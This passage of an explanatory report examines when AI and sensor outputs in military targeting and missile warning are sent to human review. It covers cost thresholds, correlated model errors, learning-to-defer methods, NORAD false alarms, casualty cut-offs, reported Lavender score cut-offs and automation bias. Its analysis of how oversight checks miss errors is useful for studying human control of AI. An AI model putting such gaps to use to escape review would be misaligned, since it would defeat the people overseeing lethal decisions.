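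As reviewers tire and miss more errors, *r* falls and fewer cases meet the formula's threshold for review. That is correct if the only alternative to review is to act on the output unreviewed, as the formula assumes. But staff can also leave a compound off the target list, which may be the better choice when *L* is large and *r* is small. If the threshold rises because reviewers are overloaded, that is a reason to add reviewers or slow the flow of cases.

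The formula also omits the errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs, and each mistake causes a loss of 50. Review is then worthwhile only when *p* × *L* × *r* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × 50. With the other values unchanged (*L* = 100, *c* = 1, *r* = 0.5), the threshold rises from 2% to about 3.9%.

Some people object to weighing mistaken civilian deaths against reviewers' time, because they believe no amount of time saved could offset such deaths. Staff who accept this view can require review of certain cases, such as every proposed strike near a school, whatever the value of *p*. They would still have to divide the remaining reviewer time among the other cases, and they can use the formula to do that.

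### What a wrong identification costs

Air defence analysts have weighed identification errors in this way. In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses for a Pentagon missile defence office, Ralston (1999) calculated which label for an unknown aircraft has the lowest expected cost. He used five labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". Only "hostile" generally leads directly to an attack. The three "unknown" labels are somewhat like Chow's refusal, because they postpone the decision.

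Ralston invented an example with four sources of information: a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, a system that recognises aircraft without their cooperation, a visual observer and a data network. Their possible outputs make 54 combinations. Each combination has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the aircraft is hostile divided by its probability if the aircraft is friendly. The strongest evidence of a hostile aircraft is no reply to the query and "hostile" from the other three sources. The ratio for that combination is 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4, or 270.

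The ratio needed for a "hostile" label is the product of two numbers. The first is the odds that an unknown aircraft is friendly. The second is how much worse it is to label a friend "hostile" than "unknown-assume enemy", divided by how much worse it is to label an enemy "unknown-assume enemy" than "hostile". In Ralston's example, 90% of aircraft are friendly, so the odds are 9, and his illustrative values make the second number 9 as well. The threshold is therefore 81, and a ratio of 270 passes it.

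If 99% of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the threshold rises to 891. None of the 54 combinations reaches it, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to label an aircraft "hostile". The strongest evidence gives a 97% probability that an aircraft is hostile in the earlier case, but only 73% in this one.

Caution reduces the share of enemies that the system labels "hostile". When 90% of aircraft are friendly, it would give that label to only 0.06% of friends, but also to only 13% of enemies. Another 65% of enemies would be labeled "unknown-assume enemy". Ralston also tried a rule that limits each kind of serious error to 1% and gives no identity when it cannot meet that limit. With mediocre sensors, it gave no identity much of the time, and someone would have to deal with those aircraft in another way.

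All his figures are illustrative, and he assumed that the sensors' errors were independent. He expected the costs to depend heavily on commanders' subjective judgement and thought accurate data on sensor performance would be the hardest to obtain. The calculation lets a commander who finds a threshold of 81 too high or too low see which assumption produced it.

### A thousand compounds and twenty reviewers

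The number of reviewers needed has to be calculated separately from the costs per case. Suppose the three image models label 1,000 compounds, 200 military and 800 civilian, and any disagreement sends a compound to a person. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on about 438 compounds. Twenty reviewers who spend three minutes on each compound can review 400 an hour.

If 1,000 compounds arrive every hour, the queue grows by 38 an hour. After eight hours, about 300 compounds are waiting, and a new one waits about 46 minutes. Reviewers could keep up by spending 2 minutes 44 seconds on each case, but they might then catch fewer errors.

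Much of this work would achieve little. About 313 of the 438 split compounds have one "military" label and two "civilian" ones, and only about 5 of those 313 are military. About 6 civilian compounds get three "military" labels, and no one would review them because their labels agree.

Shared errors make this much worse. As before, the table assumes that the models behave as a single model on a fraction of compounds equal to the correlation.

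| Correlation of errors | Compounds sent to review | Civilian compounds unanimously labelled "military" and never reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 438 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 394 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 219 | 83 |
| 1 | 0 | 160 |

As the models become more alike, fewer cases go to human review and more errors go unreviewed. A commander who watched only the review queue could mistake the shorter queue for an improvement. Disagreement between models is easy to check and a useful trigger for review, but it misses any mistake that all of them make.

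A review threshold can also account for the queue of cases awaiting review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived a rule that refers a language model's answer to an expert when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for one more review, including the extra waiting that the review causes for later cases. Their experiments set the penalties at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. A new question arrives every round, and an expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in that round.

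If review were immediate, the threshold for sending a case to a person would be a 25% chance of error. Under their formula, the waiting cost raises the threshold to at least 31% even when the queue is empty, and it rises further as cases accumulate. Once eight cases are waiting, the system accepts every new answer without review. That may be tolerable for exam questions, but in targeting, the compound should be held back when the queue is full. The researchers also assumed that experts are always right, so their formula doesn't account for mistakes by tired reviewers.

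### A fixed tolerance between two sensors

The revised flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX uses a fixed level of sensor disagreement as a trigger. In the original version, an automatic function called MCAS could push the nose down based on the reading of one angle-of-attack sensor. Faulty readings set it off before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. According to Boeing, the revised software compares both sensors, and if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not activate and the pilots fly without it.

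One fixed number is reasonable here because it controls one function with one kind of danger, and the crew can fly safely without that function. A tolerance for compounds would have to cover everything from truck counts to strikes. Comparing two sensors also fails when both give the same wrong reading, as two did on the Lufthansa A321 in 2014.

### Harm and unfamiliar inputs as triggers

Staff could instead review every compound that at least two models label "military", since that label can lead to a strike. This would send about 278 compounds to review if the models' errors are independent, and 340 if all errors are shared. Twenty reviewers could handle either number within an hour.

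Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors and staff otherwise follow the majority. If the models' errors are independent, about 42 civilian compounds would still pass as military when possible harm triggers review, compared with 45 when disagreement does. If the models share all their errors, the figures are 80 and 160. The harm trigger has a much larger advantage when errors are shared because it does not depend on the models failing separately. The cost formula also supports the harm trigger, since even with independent errors a unanimous "military" label is wrong about 4% of the time, which is above the 2% threshold.

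The drawback is that nobody reviews the compounds that the majority labels "civilian". About 6 real military compounds would be among them if errors were independent, and 20 if errors were fully shared. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed target would cause, which may be a great deal in some defensive situations.

A trigger can also respond to the input instead of the output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline. In *ambiguity rejection*, the training data includes similar cases, but the model cannot separate the classes. A walled yard with trucks may be a barracks or a builder's depot, and more training images may not help if nothing visible differs. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike anything in the training data, for example because of a broken sensor, a new region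 or deliberate deception.

Models with similar training data may all give the same confident answer to an unfamiliar image, so neither a confidence threshold nor a vote would catch it. A separate program that measures how far the image is from the training data could send it to a person before any model labels it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model but cannot learn from the model's mistakes. The filter may also miss a good decoy, which is built to look familiar.

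*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses overhead images from Houston, Germany and Russia to show why novelty matters for military software. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston might not work in Germany or Russia. The paper recommends that commanders use context and risk to set criteria for using a decision support system, and adjust or end its use when conditions change. A unit that moved to a new area could, for instance, review every "military" label until it had measured the models' accuracy there.

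### Random checks of unanimous outputs

Unanimous outputs can be wrong much more often than staff expect. Saketos and colleagues had two small Qwen models answer each question in a medical exam set 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A referral rule that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on this set as the best rule that learned from experts' answers. The agreement-based rule performed well on mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide.

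If a system accepts unanimous outputs without review, no one can tell how often they are wrong, because the correct answer becomes known only after a review. After an early run of good results, the software may stop referring a certain kind of case, and no later reviews would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues solve this by assuming low accuracy for any kind of case with few completed reviews, which sends more of those cases to experts until there is enough evidence.

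Random checks are simpler. Suppose one reviewer spends an hour on 20 randomly chosen compounds that all three models labeled "military". On average, about one of the 20 will be civilian if the models' errors are independent, and about nine if all their errors are shared. Even a reviewer who catches only half of those nine would find four or five, enough to warn staff that unanimous labels are less reliable than they assumed.

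These checks mainly help staff estimate how common errors are, and correct few of them. Twenty checks would include only about nine of the 160 wrongly labelled civilian compounds, so staff should review the rest if the checks give a bad result. The checks are also likely to miss rare failures. If one unanimous label in 100 came from a decoy, 20 checks would have only an 18% chance of including any. A reviewer using the same misleading image may also repeat the models' mistake, so at least some checks should use new imagery or a report from the ground.

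### Learning which cases to refer

Software can also be trained on past cases to predict when a person is likely to do better than a model, an approach called learning to defer. It usually combines a classifier with a gate, which sends each case to either the classifier or a human expert. During training, the system is penalized whenever the one it chose was wrong. Unlike Chow's rule, which depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong, a learned gate also accounts for the kinds of case that people get wrong.

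Most systems of this kind learn before deployment, from labelled data and records of expert decisions, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A headquarters would need records of many past compounds, with the confirmed use of each and what its analysts had concluded about it. The learned rule could still become outdated when the area, the enemy's methods or the analysts changed.

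Another weakness of the standard methods is that they assume an expert's accuracy stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulating reviewers who improve over their first few cases and then get worse as they handle more. On one set of images, the reviewers' accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and declined towards 40% to 50%. The classifier was right about 65% of the time, so an exhausted reviewer did worse than the classifier.

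The gate counts the cases the reviewer has already handled and, while the reviewer is still fresh, refers only hard cases. It was generally more accurate than four existing methods across four image sets, whatever share of the work went to people. But the reviewers were simulated, and how much they tired depended only on the number of cases, not on their difficulty. The result supports counting each reviewer's workload, though a headquarters would have to measure how its own reviewers' performance declines.

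Referring only part of a case to a person can also save reviewer time. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference. The study divided each review into ten aspects, such as evidence, originality and clarity, and had three language models score every aspect. It then examined which aspects a person should also judge to predict the reviewers' average score for the paper.

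Their rule favours human review of aspects where people's judgements vary in ways the AI's scores do not predict, provided this variation also affects the overall score. The size of the gap between AI and human scores is a poor guide to which aspects need review. If an AI rates every paper's clarity one point too high, software can subtract the point. But if it gives almost every paper the same score for evidence, only a person can tell which papers have stronger evidence.

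When asked directly for an overall score, GPT-5-mini was wrong by an average of 1.87 points on a ten-point scale. A statistical model based on its aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70. The error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the AI's scores plus human judgements on only three. With the other two language models, the error using three human-judged aspects was within 0.013 points of the error using all ten. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement between AI and human did clearly worse than the researchers' rule. With two aspects, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher.

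The rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three aspects did equally well. This suggests that staff assessing a compound might gain more from always asking a person the same one or two well-chosen questions, such as whether anyone lives there, than from using software that chooses new questions each time. This is only an analogy, since no one has run the experiment on targeting.

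A language model extracted the study's "human" judgements from existing reviews, and the scores to predict came from those same reviews. Tan and colleagues say the results are probably optimistic. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten. They did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

Their rule also never chose ethics for any number of aspects they tested. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed ethics, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. A referral system for targeting could fail in the same way, because schools and hospitals are rare among the sites it learns from and may have little effect on its average accuracy. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a person always judges such factors, and having people fully review a random sample of cases. In their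 data, always having a person judge ethics added one human judgement per paper and barely changed the prediction error.

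## Review thresholds that armed forces have used

Armed forces have mostly set their review thresholds by order or habit, without calculating the harm errors would cause or the time and effort reviews would take. In US missile warning, officers compared readings from different kinds of sensor before concluding that an attack was under way. US commanders in Iraq and Syria referred a strike to a higher commander when they expected it to kill more than a set number of civilians. Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a computer-generated score to choose targets in Gaza, which the army denies.

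### Two kinds of sensor

In 1980, a Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine off the coast could have arrived sooner. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, watched for both. After a series of false alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system worked.

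Satellites scanned for the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars were supposed to detect the missile minutes later. Engineers call this dual phenomenology because the two sensors respond to different physical effects. Some events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but a radar would detect no missile.

Hart and Goldwater call this a critical cross-check for ambiguous data, but they don't describe a rule that both sensors had to report before anyone acted. Some precautions began after a single indication.

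The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup site, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. NORAD then sent the other three its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's account of a submarine launch with the sensor data.

### A ladder of conferences

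When the data were ambiguous, the four command posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels, and each level brought in more senior people. The counts in the table come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
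| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | 0 | 0 |

Over these 18 months, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats, and only four cases went up to a threat assessment. There were many routine calls because the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. In principle, NORAD's commander decided whether a case moved up, but Pentagon duty officers convened at least two of the four threat assessments themselves.

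On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he recalled hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

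Odom noted that the White House could have put the president on the line at once, but would have had only uncertain data to give him. Escalating a case brought in people with more authority but did not produce more evidence.

Agreement between sensors would not have settled every case either. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise in March 1980, and that the projected impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The launches were real, but the officers still had to work out where that missile was going.

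### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning computers. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's processed display showed an attack, but the satellites and radars that should have supplied its data were working normally and had detected none. According to Brown, the conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes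 after the test data appeared.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House aide, and links its account to this alarm. In Gates's account, Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected no launches.

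Sources disagree about the cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion and says that test software had somehow passed into the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the failure. Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning all concerned. The Air Force then set up a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

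According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers doubted the warning from the start because tension between the two countries was low. In a crisis, an attack would have been more likely, so they would have had more reason to believe the same display, just when acting on a false warning would be most dangerous. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officials might then have launched bombers or done worse.

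### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC staff phoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), it soon showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

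The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. As Hart and Goldwater explain, they had three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- The command posts were receiving different numbers. In a working system, all four would have had the same data.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered precautions. As a result, another aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

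The fault was in a communications device at NORAD. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the errors.

Three days later, on 6 June, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had added a software check after the earlier alarm, but it did not stop the bad messages. The sources disagree about how far the review went. GAO counts it as a fifth threat assessment conference, while the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says the review stayed below that level. Hart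 and Goldwater also list no such conference for that day.

NORAD and SAC then made several changes:

- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts.
- Line checks no longer used the format of an attack warning.
- NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bomber force.

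### A low threshold for precautions, a high one for retaliation

The last change raised the threshold for alerting SAC's bombers. Until then, the duty officer had to alert them on any indication of an attack. A Department of Defense memo defended this practice. The bombers waited on the ground and might not get away in time unless their readiness rose on any warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines does little harm, and the crew can switch them off again. Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, so ordering one required much stronger evidence and more senior people, which fits the cost formula.

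Whether these safeguards left enough margin is still in dispute. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. In later testimony to Congress, GAO said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In the late 1970s, the United States added an option to its war plans to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. According to the National Security Archive, nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair thinks this weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack had really begun. Choosing that option for strategic reasons would also have cut the time for review.

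False alarms also affect how people treat the next warning. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of stray data. The officials they questioned broadly agreed that the people who judge whether an attack is real should not also manage the response.

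### Approval by expected civilian deaths

In the air campaign against the Islamic State, commanders used a different trigger: how many civilians they expected a strike to kill. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis for estimating harm to civilians and their property:

1. Initial analysis
2. General analysis for precision-guided munitions
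3. Weaponeering analysis
4. Refined analysis
5. Casualty analysis

Broadly, an analyst looks for homes, schools and other civilian sites close enough for a weapon to damage. If there are none, the assessment can stop at a low level. Otherwise, the analyst examines the particular weapon and ways to limit its effects, such as changing the direction of attack. At level 5, the analyst uses population density tables to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

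Commanders compared that estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. If expected deaths exceeded the NCV, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president, as Defense Daily reported.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who took part in those operations, traces the idea to a missed opportunity on 7 October 2001, when a US drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. At a conference some months later, US Central Command worked out limits on expected civilian deaths in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six who expected four deaths could go ahead without further argument.

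The number therefore required a senior person to decide on strikes above it and left lawyers less room to object to strikes below it. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and for much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets. It also varied with the target's importance. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander.

Review above the cut-off could be very light. Gersten said he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. He added that when there was time for a discussion, it could take hours. If a reviewer never refuses, it is impossible to tell from the requests alone whether the review catches mistakes. The reviews may still have been useful, because officers may have asked only when they had a strong case.

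The Pentagon removed the civilian casualty cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said they had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects to a limit of zero, arguing that it is stricter than international law and can prolong a war, which gives an enemy such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that having a number forces commanders to discuss civilian deaths at all. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits reduced civilian harm. Casualty estimates have continued, and the Joint Staff's course syllabus of August 2026 still includes a worksheet for them.

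### What a casualty estimate misses

A casualty cut-off depends on the accuracy of the estimate that staff compare with it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recalled using old census figures for these estimates and said the Pentagon had not checked its predictions against actual deaths in more than 20 years. The Pentagon said it was impractical to produce statistics on a single tool's effectiveness. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, since he had seen predicted and actual harm differ.

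In March 2017, a US aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The Pentagon said the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had placed there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A review threshold of 10 or even 50 expected civilian deaths would not have sent the decision to a higher commander, because nobody had counted the people inside before the strike.

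A wrong identification can hide even more deaths. The Joint Staff rewrote the first question in its method to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the analyst's job. Suppose the file lists a compound as a barracks, and the analyst expects the bomb to kill two neighbours. With a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths, the decision stays with the local commander. If the compound is actually a school with 60 children inside, the strike would kill 62 civilians. The file would still show two, even if the analyst calculated correctly, because the children would be counted as soldiers.

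Disagreement between advisers does not affect this trigger. Even if one of three image models labeled the compound civilian, the estimate would still be two deaths. The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, but that helps only if someone has added the school to the list.

Staff could include the chance of misidentification in the estimate. When all three image models label the compound military and their errors are independent, there is about a 4% chance that it is civilian. A 4% chance of killing 60 children adds about 2.5 expected deaths to those of the two neighbours, for a total of about 4.5, just below the cut-off. If the models share all their errors, the chance that the compound is civilian is 47%, and the expected number of deaths rises to about 30, which would require higher approval. The officer should also see the worst case, because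 an average can make a small chance of a massacre look minor.

### Reported score cut-offs in Gaza

Most of what is public about Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored people, comes from one journalist, Yuval Abraham. His article *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023.

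They told him that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a cut-off could become targets. The article gives no figure for the cut-off, but one officer said that his superiors kept demanding more targets, and that the army lowered the cut-off on days when too few people scored above it. At its peak, he said, the system had marked 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list also included police officers and civil defence workers.

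The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found that Lavender had identified about 90% correctly. The army then approved its large-scale use. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant.

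Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed strikes it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, 2024) later reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This is separate evidence for a looser casualty limit, but it doesn't confirm how the army used Lavender's scores.

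The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly marked people. The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged the Gospel and described its output as recommendations for a human analyst. Abraham's earlier article, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year in Gaza. Abraham's reporting gives no score cut-off or error rate for the Gospel, so the figures for Lavender should not be applied to it.

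The Israeli military rejected this account of Lavender. In a statement that the Guardian published, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian's article on Lavender drew on interviews that Abraham shared with the newspaper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The moving cut-off, the 90% result and the 20-second checks come from anonymous testimony, and nobody outside the military has been able to test them against its records.

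### How a threshold moves

The table compares the three practices.

| | US missile warning, 1980 | US casualty cut-offs, until 2018 | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible launch or ambiguous data | Expected civilian deaths above a set number | A score above a cut-off put a person forward as a target |
| Reviewer | Duty officers, then senior officers, then the president | A more senior commander, up to the president | An intelligence officer |
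| Time | Minutes | From a short phone call to several hours | About 20 seconds |
| Who changed it | NORAD and SAC, after investigations | Senior commanders and the president | The army, during the war; who approved each change is not public |

Lowering a casualty limit sends more strikes to a senior officer, while lowering a score cut-off puts more people on a target list. A commander who hears only that staff have "adjusted the threshold" therefore cannot tell whether the change makes the system more or less cautious.

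The changes were also made in different circumstances. After the false alarms of 1980, NORAD and SAC tightened their checks in peacetime, while Congress was investigating. The US military relaxed its limit of zero at the end of 2016, during the fight against the Islamic State. The Mosul strike came a few months later, although the investigation attributed its approval to missing information rather than to the higher limit. If Abraham's sources are right, the army lowered Lavender's cut-off during a bombing campaign because it was running out of targets, so the threshold came to depend on the demand for targets instead of the risk of error.

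Lowering the cut-off can look like a technical change because someone only edits a number in a program, and nobody has to propose killing more civilians. But an accuracy figure measured at one cut-off does not apply to a lower one. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80, and 10% of them are not militants. Lowering the cut-off to 70 adds 5,000 people with weaker scores, of whom perhaps 30% are not militants. The list grows by half, but the number of people wrongly on it rises from 1,000 to 2,500. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 83%, so staff who still quoted the old figure would be wrong.

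Checking a fresh random sample of the 5,000 additional people would reveal this before anyone acted on the new list. The commander would then have to approve the inclusion of 1,500 more people listed by mistake, which is harder to treat as a software setting than changing a threshold from 80 to 70.

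## Whether human review catches the errors

A review threshold determines which cases reach a person, but that person may still miss a mistake. The cost formula for review therefore depends heavily on *r*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. To catch an error, a reviewer needs authority to refuse the output, time to examine it, information that the models have not already filtered, and skill at the task. Accidents and experiments give some evidence on each of these requirements. Reviewers have accepted wrong outputs and have also rejected correct ones.

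### Deference and override

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The machine's advice was wrong, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a launch. Relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias.

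In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but data in the ship's Aegis system showed that the aircraft was climbing. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that output with their own wrong judgement. This may overstate how explicit the Aegis output was, since people still have to interpret height and transponder readings. But the system's data were more accurate than the belief the crew acted on.

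An order to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. Training that only warns against automation bias can lead operators to disregard a system that is right, as happened with the airliner.

The Patriot case also shows that formal authority to reject a system's advice may have little effect where accepting it is normal practice. Experiments are less informative about this because participants can usually reject advice without angering a commander or delaying an operation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if standard procedures required troops to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the results could be bad even if no individual operator were biased.

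### A test with aircraft silhouettes

Horowitz and Kahn designed a test of how people use advice, and Kahn and colleagues later gave it to military cadets. Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which they could not see all the features clearly.

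After participants gave each timed answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and they could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most. The estimated probability of changing an answer after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top. The 16% estimate is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum on the background scale.

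The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer could either correct an error or introduce one. A better measure is the share of changes that corrected an error. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

Most participants had little skill at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People with no correct practice answers changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

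### How West Point cadets compared

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI identification 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time.

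Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

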